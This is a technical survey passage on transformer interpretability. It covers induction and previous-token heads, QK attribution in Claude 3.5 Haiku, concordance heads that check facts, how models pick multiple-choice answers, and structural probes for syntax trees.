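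Write $B$ for the OV circuit of the previous-token head. At the position of "Sally" this head reads "Aunt" and adds $B\,e(\text{Aunt})$, a vector that marks the position as "preceded by Aunt". Let $W$ be the QK circuit of the induction head. Its score from position $i$ to position $j$ then contains the term

$$e(t_i)^\top\, W B\; e(t_{j-1})$$

which compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If $WB$ gives a high value for two identical tokens and a low value otherwise, the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally". The head's OV circuit copies "Sally" from there and makes it more likely as the next token. This is K-composition, since the earlier head has changed a key.

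For illustration, suppose the text is a start marker followed by "Aunt Sally Uncle Bob Aunt", the term above is 4 for a match and 0 otherwise, and all other terms are zero.

| Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score from the last "Aunt" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | preceded by start marker | 0 | 0.02 |
| Aunt | preceded by start marker | 0 | 0.02 |
| Sally | preceded by Aunt | 4 | 0.92 |
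| Uncle | preceded by Sally | 0 | 0.02 |
| Bob | preceded by Uncle | 0 | 0.02 |
| Aunt | preceded by Bob | 0 | 0.02 |

If "Sally" and "Bob" swap places, the large weight moves to "Bob". Without the previous-token head, all six positions get the same weight. The small weights on the other positions also affect the output. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that when scores are limited in size, the circuit blends several continuations instead of strictly copying one, much as older statistical language models kept some probability for word sequences absent from their training data.

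The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it should also work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues repeated a sequence of random tokens three times, and the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. The heads' weights also fit the explanation, because the matrix that should match tokens and the matrix that should copy them both have mostly positive eigenvalues, which is roughly what matching and copying require.

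Interventions confirm that the second head depends on the first. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, studied the circuit in a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. On repeated random tokens, one of its induction heads put 70% of its attention on the right position, but only 1% after they removed the two previous-token heads. They also built the circuit by hand, without copying any trained weights, in a model whose other weights were random. Before any training, that model's four induction heads put 74% to 81% of their attention on the right position.

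The evidence from larger models is less clear. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B reduced the rate of correct continuations of synthetic repeats from 4.05% to zero, while ablating random heads did no harm. In OLMoE, ablating the previous-token heads lowered the rate from 4.8% to 0.3%, but ablating random heads also lowered it, to 1.3%. Even the intact models rarely succeeded at this test, so it is weak evidence of how well they normally repeat phrases.

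### How a head finds the previous token

A previous-token head has to select a position regardless of the word there. Position vectors make this possible if their coordinates come in pairs of the form $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, as in the original transformer. Moving back one position then rotates each pair by an angle that is the same everywhere in the text. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's QK circuit can contain this rotation. Each pair then contributes $\cos(\omega(i-1-j))$ to the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$, which is highest at $j = i-1$.

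Heads in the smallest GPT-2 seem to rely more on the causal mask, although its learned position vectors form a helix and they could use the same method. Giving ten neighbouring positions the same averaged vector barely changes the main previous-token heads, so these heads cannot be reading exact positions from those vectors.

Some early heads spread their attention over all the preceding text, so their output changes gradually with position. Heads in layers 2 and 3, counting from 0, use this to give later positions higher scores. The mask hides everything after the current token, so the current token would score highest. But these heads also give low scores to tokens that match the current one, so the previous token scores highest instead. A head in layer 4 combines their outputs and attends almost exclusively to the previous token.

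Position vectors in the residual stream allow a second method of induction, which Elhage and colleagues associate with "pointer arithmetic". One head copies the position vector of the first "Aunt" to the second "Aunt", and a later head shifts it by one position and uses it as a query. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's query.

Rotary encoding instead splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query and key are the same for every token, only the distance $\Delta = i - j$ between the two positions can affect the score. Fittschen and colleagues write it as

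$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_p A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p)$$

where $\theta_p$ is the speed at which pair $p$ rotates, and the amplitude $A_p$ and phase $\varphi_p$ depend on the query and key. Setting $\varphi_p = \theta_p$ makes every pair peak at $\Delta = 1$, the previous token. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. It contributes its full amplitude at the previous token, 54% of it at the current token and two tokens back, and −42% three tokens back. The slowest pairs hardly change over such distances.

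*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any fixed text length, a head with rotary encoding can attend to the previous token with a weight arbitrarily close to 1. A head without position encoding cannot, because repeated copies of a token can have identical keys. The paper also reports a previous-token head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that relies mostly on the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions.

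In the small model that Fittschen and colleagues studied, the nearly constant queries and keys come from the MLP in layer 0, which writes much the same vector at every position, along with other information. When they set the MLP's output to zero, the attention of one head in layer 1 to the previous token fell from 99% to 3%. Replacing the output with its average over text left the head intact. Even this simple step therefore depends on the MLP as well as attention, although the MLP contributes nothing to it that is specific to the text.

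The induction heads in the same model mainly use the slow pairs, which account for 84% to 88% of the strength of their queries and keys. Slow pairs suit these heads because a match on "Aunt" should count whether the first mention was ten tokens ago or a hundred. Barbero and colleagues suspect a similar split in Gemma. They also prove that a head with a single rotating pair cannot reliably pick out a chosen token if the text is long enough.

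The cleanest previous-token head is in layer 4 of the smallest GPT-2, layer 1 of Fittschen and colleagues' model, and the first layer of Gemma. This fits Busigin and Pinter's suggestion that rotary models can find the previous position in one step, though the three models differ in many other ways.

### What a single attention layer cannot do

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Their one-layer models instead had cruder heads that copy an earlier token if it often follows the current one. Such a head might attend from "Aunt" to any earlier name. It could favour "Sally" over "Bob", but it would do so regardless of which name appeared first.

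A one-layer model can come closer to induction in one special case. A tokenizer may keep "Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. A head in the model can then attend from "R" to an earlier whole "Ralph" and predict "alph". The single token already contains both parts, so no earlier head has to join them.

Sanford and colleagues prove a general limit. Take a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision. If it solves the induction task for every sequence of length $n$ over an alphabet of just three symbols, then

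$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

for some constant $C$. Its size must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$, provided the vocabulary has no more than $n$ tokens.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$. Bob needs one of them, but only he knows which. Since Alice can't know which bit to send, her message must have at least $k$ bits. Now they form the sequence

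$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

Bob sets $e_i$ to "?" just before the bit he wants and to 0 everywhere else, so induction from the final "?" must return that bit.

In a one-layer model, the keys and values at Alice's positions depend only on her own symbols and their positions. For each head, she can compute the weighted average of her values and their total weight, and send both to Bob. He combines these with his own symbols to compute the model's answer. Her message takes about $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ can't be much smaller than $k$. This argument fails with two layers, because the first layer can write Bob's "?" into the position of the bit that follows it.

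The result covers any position encoding that acts on each query, key and value separately. It also covers any processing of the final position after attention, so adding an MLP there doesn't help. It does not cover layers that mix neighbouring tokens before attention, as the short convolutions in the Qwen design could. It also doesn't rule out one-layer induction at ordinary sizes. One layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and uses 768-coordinate vectors, so at 16 bits per number $hmp$ is about 147,000, while the model reads at most 1,024 tokens. Stronger evidence about practice comes from an earlier training study, cited by Sanford and colleagues, in which two-layer models learned an induction task and one-layer models had difficulty.

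Induction can also require matching more than one token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match any fixed number of preceding tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) finds that in trained models, some induction heads respond to long matching passages and others to short ones, which may explain why models have so many induction heads.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

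Random tokens show what an attention head can do without meaningful text. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) study what drives attention in an ordinary sentence. They use a method they call QK attribution, which breaks each attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features.

They first train sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features. At position $i$,

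$$x_i = \sum_a f_a^{(i)} v_a + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $v_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a^{(i)}$ is how strongly it is active, $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, the part of the hidden state that the features miss. Before scaling, the attention score is $x_i^\top W x_j$. Substituting the sum for both vectors and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} f_a^{(i)} f_c^{(j)}\, v_a^\top W v_c \;+\; \sum_a f_a^{(i)}\, v_a^\top W b \;+\; \sum_c f_c^{(j)}\, b^\top W v_c \;+\; b^\top W b \;+\; E_{ij}$$

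where $E_{ij}$ collects every product that contains an error. The terms add up exactly to the score. In the first sum, a pair contributes only if both features are active and the head's weights connect them. The factor $v_a^\top W v_c$ is fixed after training, so it is an affinity between features, just as the first term in Kamoda and colleagues' analysis was an affinity between tokens.

The method also has to identify which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues trace how a feature $s$ at one position contributes to a feature $t$ at a later position in the next layer. The share that passes through one head is

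$$f_s f_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_O W_V v_s\big)\,A_{ts}$$

with $A_{ts}$ the attention weight between the two positions. They call this share the head's loading, and they apply QK attribution to the heads with the highest loadings.

Besides sparse autoencoders, another way to find the pairs is a singular value decomposition of $W$, which writes the score as a sum over pairs of directions taken from the head's own weights. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) use this method in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. In a toy model with known features, the directions lined up with the feature pairs that the head had learned to attend to. In GPT-2 and Pythia, where the true features are unknown, they confirmed a prediction that follows from such an alignment.

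### "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Mary Sue"

An analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Aunt Sally" found both steps of the textbook induction circuit. First, attention heads move information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally", where it activates features for "the last token was Aunt" and for the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to the first "Sally" and copy the name.

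The reasons for attending differ from the textbook account. In the first step, the scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side. These key-side features also respond to words like "Mr." In the second step, the heads combine a cue that favours any name with one that favours names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second cue by steering, or changing the strength of a feature while the model runs. They selected the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads, and reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The information that the heads could copy stayed the same. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead, so the features help the model find the name.

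They probably had to steer so many heads because later heads compensate when others stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough.

The prompt contains only one name, so either cue is enough to find "Sally". If the text also mentioned an Uncle Bob, neither would distinguish him from her. A second prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", does reveal an exact match. At the second "Mary", which Haiku correctly continues with "Sue", two matches add to the score independently:

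- "Mary" on the query side with "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, which is textbook induction
- "name of aunt/uncle" on both sides

Combinations across these matches, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little, so the head is adding up at least two separate comparisons. Several weaker comparisons also contribute. For example, the query-side bias interacts with name features on the key side, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

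### Exact and loose matching

The contrast with the textbook circuit depends partly on how researchers choose heads. Fittschen and colleagues looked for heads that work on random tokens, and this test favours heads that ignore meaning. The queries and keys of their two previous-token heads were 97% to 98% constant across tokens. Kamath and colleagues selected heads that mattered for a sentence about an aunt, where titles and first names are useful cues. They also left positional information out of this analysis, so nearness may still help a first name attend to the right title, especially when the text contains several titles.

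*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Haiku's heads on ordinary text and found induction heads throughout the network. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match a word with its translation or opposite, and others match "aunt" with "uncle".

One such head works on rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query side has a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key side has one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so only the QK circuit differs. In these heads, as in the two-head circuit, the key encodes what came before the attended position, but it can encode a sound or a category as well as a particular token.

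### What the feature pairs leave out

QK attribution explains a single score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A position can receive the most attention because a negative term lowers another position's score. Kamath and colleagues can see these terms but have to look for them by hand.

The listed feature pairs also explain only part of a score if much of it falls into the error terms, $E_{ij}$. In a multiple-choice example, errors hid the inputs from other tokens that would have shown how Haiku recognized the correct answer.

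A list of feature pairs for one sentence also doesn't establish how a head behaves elsewhere. Luger and colleagues describe an early head in Haiku that attends in three unrelated cases: from one line break to an earlier one, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in "1776". In the case of years, the attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head joins the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that the attributions had not revealed.

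## Checking whether two words fit together

Induction heads mostly match two references to the same token, such as "Mary" and "token after Mary". Other questions require the model to compare two different things. When Claude 3.5 Haiku has to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", it answers "Yes", but it answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". The weights can store the fact that bananas are yellow, but the model has to work out from the sentence whether it agrees with that fact.

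Kamath and colleagues expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence of this, so they traced the answers "yes" and "no" backwards through the model's learned features. "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements.

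The plausible-property and discordant-statement features both took strong input from the position of "banana". This input was a mixture of general noun features and banana features. It was similar in the two prompts, and the small differences did not explain the opposite answers. But the attention heads that carried it were different.

### Concordance and discordance heads

At the position of the colour word, one group of heads attends to "banana" if the colour fits, and another group attends to it if it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance heads and discordance heads. QK attribution shows that "yellow" and "banana" features together raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads. "Red" and "banana" features do the reverse. The concordance heads' OV circuits then turn features at "banana" into the plausible-property feature, while the discordance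 heads' OV circuits produce the discordant-statement feature.

A toy version can represent each word with one number. Let "yellow" be 1, "red" −1, and "banana" 1, because bananas are yellow. The QK circuit is then also a single number, say 3 for a concordance head and −3 for a discordance head. Suppose the only other token each head can attend to is a start marker, with a score of 0.

| Colour in the question | Concordance score | Weight on "banana" | Discordance score | Weight on "banana" |
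|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3 | 0.95 | −3 | 0.05 |
| red | −3 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.95 |

The real QK circuits show a similar difference in sign. If $x$ is an eigenvector of the matrix $W$ with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$x^\top W x = \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

so a direction with a positive eigenvalue raises the score when it is present at both positions, and one with a negative eigenvalue lowers it. The eigenvalues skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. This check doesn't depend on how researchers label the features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains the same pattern in induction heads: a matrix that connects each feature mainly to its own counterpart is roughly diagonal, which gives it positive eigenvalues.

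Eigenvalues describe how a direction matches itself, so they matter for "yellow" and "banana" only if the two words' vectors overlap. Luger and colleagues measured this overlap for countries and cities in Haiku. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of 0.17. One head's query and key weights changed this to −0.47, while the value for cities in other countries was near zero. This fits an earlier test, in which they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head behaved less consistently on ordinary text, and some of its strongest examples did not involve places.

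Kamath and colleagues tested the banana circuit by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one, only in the query-side input to the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer.

Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24×4 = 1023331 from the size of the answer alone.

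In this circuit, the knowledge that bananas are yellow is in the learned features and the weights that connect them, and doesn't depend on the text. Attention applies that knowledge to the colour in this sentence. The heads then store a result labelled "plausible property" or "discordant statement", and neither label mentions the fruit or the colour. The vectors for both words are still in the residual stream, but the heads don't need to write a separate record of the pair. Kamath and colleagues leave open which kinds of properties these heads can check, and exactly what the OV circuits use at "banana" to produce the result.

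### Checking a sum

The same heads distinguish "18+5=23", which Haiku accepts, from "18+6=23", which it rejects. The query side at "23" has a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5. This feature raises the concordance scores and lowers the discordance scores when paired with "5" on the key side, and does the opposite when paired with "6".

Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear evidence that Haiku first computes the sum and then compares it with "23". But some computation seems to come first, because the interval from 18 to 23 depends on both numbers, and earlier layers must have combined them before the heads could compare the result with "5" or "6". The model may therefore still compute first and then compare, using the missing second number instead of the sum.

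In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) present more direct evidence that models can check a sum without computing it first. They gave four small open models short word problems with solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and asked them whether each solution was valid. In the middle layers they found consistency heads, which attend from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum when the two agree.

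Each test pair consisted of a faulty solution and a correct one. Qwen2.5 1.5B judged about 60% of the pairs correctly when only the equation's result or only the final answer was wrong, and 12% when both were wrong in the same way, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". But all four models gave the right sum every time when they completed the equation themselves.

Qwen checks the answer in its middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum from its hidden states only in the higher layers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the hidden state from layer 22 to the residual stream at layer 1, accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The model could therefore use the sum for checking, but the sum was normally available too late. Haiku's check seems less superficial, because "18+5=23" contains no second copy of the answer to compare with the first.

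### Finding the option marked as correct

In a multiple-choice question, the model must both recognize the right option and output its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, show that a model can have some of the first ability without the second. On a broad knowledge test with four options, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 32% when it was tested by ranking the texts of the options, but 26% when it had to choose a letter, about the same as guessing. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 65% by ranking and 68% by letter.

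Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. At the end of the prompt, a small group of heads attends to option B because "correct answer" features are active there. The query-side bias makes these heads attend more to correct answers in general, and a feature that is active when Haiku is about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens the effect. Weakening the "correct answer" features at B and adding them at A or C changed Haiku's answer.

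These heads read a result that earlier components have computed. The features seem to combine "1945", recognized as the year the war ended, with information from the question. Because of error terms, how that information arrives can't be traced, so it is unknown whether concordance heads do the checking here.

Luger and colleagues later examined one of these heads on ordinary text, and none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend more generally to content that the model has marked as relevant, for example when the model classifies a text's sentiment.

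Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, measured this kind of reading in four families of open models. They found that the score a "decision head" gives to position $j$ is approximately a product of three numbers:

$$s_j \approx (u_q^\top r_T)\,(u_q^\top W u_k)\,(u_k^\top r_j)$$

Here $r_T$ is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, $r_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, and $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the option with the largest value along $u_k$ gets the most attention. The ranking therefore depends only on what earlier layers have stored at each option, whereas the score in the banana question depends on how the colour and the fruit match.

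A misleading passage in the prompt can change that stored value. Sun and colleagues took questions that Llama 3 answered wrongly after such a passage. In one decision head, they restored only the attention pattern from a run without the passage. This raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 when they restored the head's whole output. The head mostly copies whichever option it attends to.

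### Choosing the content before the letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when a model turns its choice of an option into a letter. They used Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. One set of questions was about school science, and the other only required copying a colour, as in "This object is white. What color is this object?"

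At the line break after each option, a linear probe could detect whether that option was correct. Wong and colleagues trained the probe on the science questions, but it also identified the right colour every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen. They trained a second probe to identify the winning option among all four. It succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in later layers near the end of the prompt.

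In normal prompts the first option is always labeled A, so the second probe could be reading either an option's position in the list or its letter. Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters without changing the order of the options. After the last option, the probe still identified the correct option's position, but not its new letter. Just before the answer, it identified the new letter instead. They conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and then bind it to a letter.

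Other studies also find that the answer letter appears late. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that interventions can separate the position of the right answer from the answer token in many layers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. Some models first favoured the usual letters A to D and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers.

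To test whether the models use the correctness signal after each option, Wong and colleagues patched it between two prompts. Suppose white is the right answer in both, with the letter A in the original and B in the altered prompt, where A now belongs to grey. With $w$ for the probe's direction, scaled to length one, they changed the altered prompt's hidden state $r$ only along that direction:

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r + \big(w^\top r_{\text{original}} - w^\top r\big)\,w$$

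They took the original vector from either the option with the same content or the one with the same letter. They measured how far the model's output score for A returned to its original value, where 1 is a full return.

| Model | Source of the patch | Correctness direction only | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | same content | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | same letter | 0.87 | 0.94 |
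| Qwen3 8B | same content | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | same letter | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Wong and colleagues take the middle column as a sign that the signal is tied to the letter, but a signal that only marks an option as correct would give the same pattern. White is correct in both prompts, so copying its mark from one to the other changes nothing. Patching by letter moves the mark to grey, and the model shifts towards A. Patching the whole vector for white also shifts the model towards A, probably because the vector carries the letter A along with the mark. The results were similar when the researchers swapped the contents instead of the letters, except that patching the whole vector by letter had little effect in Llama.

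The evidence for an early overall decision is weaker. Patching the second probe's directions after the last option barely changed the answer, even though the winner was readable there. Patching worked only near the end of the prompt, most strongly at the final opening bracket. The models clearly use the marks on individual options, but they may not use the winner that is readable at the end of the list. Both models are fairly small, and the study used a single prompt format.

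### When the question comes last

A model can mark the right option while processing the list only if the question comes first. Otherwise, the causal mask prevents the options' positions from receiving information about the question, so the model has to match the question to an option later.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When the question comes last, certain heads have a query that represents the condition, such as "is a fruit", and keys that represent what each item is. The researchers moved these queries from a prompt about fruit into a prompt with a different list and a request for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then ranked the fruit in the new list above the other items. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose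 the unrelated item in 78% of cases. The heads could not do the same for rhymes, so they seem to compare meanings rather than sounds.

When the question came first, moving the queries had almost no effect, and the model relied on marks stored with the items. When Sen Sharma and colleagues added such a mark to an item that answered neither of the two questions in the experiment, the model chose that item. The added mark had little influence when the question came last.

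The two methods partly overlap. When the researchers moved queries from prompts with the question first into prompts with the question last, the queries still steered the choice in 40% of cases. The model therefore represents the condition in its queries even when it mainly relies on the stored marks.

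## Reading a sentence's dependency tree from hidden states

The heads that compare "yellow" with "banana" link one pair of words, but a full dependency tree links every word except the main verb to the word it depends on. A model's output doesn't show this tree, so researchers train probes to read it from hidden states. Much of this work builds on *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019), which tested whether distances between word vectors match distances in the tree.

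### Distances that encode a tree

The tree distance $d_T(i,j)$ between words $i$ and $j$ is the number of edges on the path between them. Two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1, so the distances between all pairs determine the tree except for the direction of its edges.

Hidden states also encode meaning, word form and much else, so their raw distances mix all of this together. The structural probe first multiplies each hidden state by a matrix $B$, which is the same for every sentence, and then computes the squared distance:

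$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts only $B$, so that these values come close to the tree distances in annotated sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\, d_T(i,j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \Big|$$

Here $s$ runs over the sentences and $|s|$ is the number of words in each. For a new sentence, the probe computes the distance between every pair of words, and an algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree from these distances. It can connect the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any connection that would close a loop. UUAS measures how well this tree matches the true one.

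Take the four words "Senators avoid spicy dishes". The true edges are senators–avoid, avoid–dishes and spicy–dishes. Suppose the hidden states have four coordinates, with invented values:

- avoid: (0, 0, 0, 0)
- senators: (1, 0, 0, 2)
- dishes: (0, 1, 0, 2)
- spicy: (0, 1, 1, 0)

The last coordinate marks plural nouns, so in the raw vectors "senators" is closer to "dishes" than to "avoid". If $B$ removes that coordinate, the squared distances match the tree exactly. The final column of the table shows the result if the model instead places "spicy" too close to "avoid", at (0, 0.5, 0.8) in the remaining three coordinates.

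| Pair | Tree distance | Raw squared distance | After $B$ | After $B$, "spicy" misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| senators–avoid | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| avoid–dishes | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| spicy–dishes | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| senators–dishes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| avoid–spicy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| senators–spicy | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1.89 |

With "spicy" misplaced, the algorithm connects it to both "dishes" and "avoid", then connects "senators" to "avoid". Two of the three edges are correct, so UUAS is 67%. Connecting each word to the next one produces the same tree and the same UUAS. The three distance errors total 2.33. The loss counts each pair in both orders and divides by 16, which gives 0.29.

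Hewitt and Manning used squared distance because it worked better in practice. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, explain why it suits trees. In the toy example, every edge is a step of length 1 at a right angle to all the others, so by the Pythagorean theorem the squared distance between words $m$ edges apart is $m$. They prove that any tree with $n$ words can be laid out this way in $n-1$ dimensions.

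Ordinary distance can't represent every tree. In "Senators often avoid dishes", the other three words all depend on "avoid", so each should be 1 away from it and 2 away from the others. Any two of them would then have to lie on opposite sides of "avoid", which is impossible for all three pairs at once.

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a network could get roughly the right distances by placing each word one random step from its governor. BERT's actual layout is less regular. Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of an edge ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

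Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to recover the direction of edges. In this probe, the squared length of a word's vector should match the word's depth in the tree. In the toy example, the squared length is 0 for "avoid", 1 for "senators" and "dishes", and 2 for "spicy". Of two linked words, the one with the shorter vector is the governor.

### What the layers added in BERT and ELMo

The original tests used BERT and ELMo, an older model with recurrent layers instead of attention, on annotated text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Both models are out of date, but Hewitt and Manning's baselines still show how to separate what the layers contribute from what the embeddings already contain.

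| Input to the probe | UUAS | Root of the tree identified |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's input embeddings | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Averages of those embeddings, weighted by nearness | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Those embeddings after one untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
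| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

ELMo's first layer scores 50 points higher than its embeddings, but that gap overstates what the model has learned about grammar. The embeddings contain no information about word order, so the probe does worse with them than a baseline that links each word to the next. An untrained layer with random weights accounts for 33 of the 50 points, and training adds the other 17. The untrained layer's trees are mostly small variations on the baseline's chain of neighbouring words. These baselines are only a rough guide for BERT, whose embeddings are different and include position.

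The embeddings work much better for finding the root, usually the main verb, and are enough to identify it in over half of the sentences. Word form and part of speech probably help.

The tree also takes up little of the hidden state. Increasing $B$'s output beyond 64 or 128 coordinates brought no further improvement, although the models' hidden states have 768 or 1,024.

### Checking what the probe itself has learned

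Since Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on annotated trees, part of its score could reflect what the probe learned from those trees rather than what the hidden states encode. The probe could not recover trees from ELMo's context-free word embeddings, so it evidently can't parse from word identities alone. More flexible probes are harder to trust because they can learn more of the parsing themselves.

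*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task to test such probes. For dependency edges, the control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: the word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real edges minus its accuracy on the control task.

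On ELMo's first layer, a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, found the right governor for 89.0% of words and followed the random rules for 82.4%. A small neural network with one hidden layer found 92.3% of governors but followed the random rules for 93.0%. The network's better score on grammar is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes more of the tree than the bilinear probe could find. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, raised the bilinear probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, from 6.6 to 16.7 points, but raised the network's only to 0.7.

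The control can change which layer looks best. For parts of speech, probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that word identity is easier to read there. A plot of raw probe accuracy by layer can therefore mislead, even when the differences are reliable.

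Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures what a layer adds to a chosen baseline. With the input embedding as the baseline, the gain at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{gain}_\ell = S\big([h^{(0)},\, h^{(\ell)}]\big) - S\big(h^{(0)}\big)$$

where $S$ is the probe's score and the brackets mean that the probe reads both vectors. If the embedding alone gives 60% and the two together give 75%, the layer adds 15 points. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) likewise measured how much information each layer gains. *Derivational Probing* points out that both methods have focused on specific tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, and don't show where the model builds the parts of a tree.

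Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, subtracting the input embedding from every hidden state before training their probes. This removes the original vector, but not any information about the word's identity that later layers may have added.

Word meaning can also help a probe, which might link "eat" to "apple" simply because apples are eaten. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this with sentences made of invented words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as evidence that probes may not generalize to such sentences. In the 2025 paper's own tests, though, a word's predictability had little effect on whether the probe found its links. Both results can be right, because an unexpected real word still has an embedding that indicates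 its part of speech, whereas an invented word may not.

### Phrases first, clauses later

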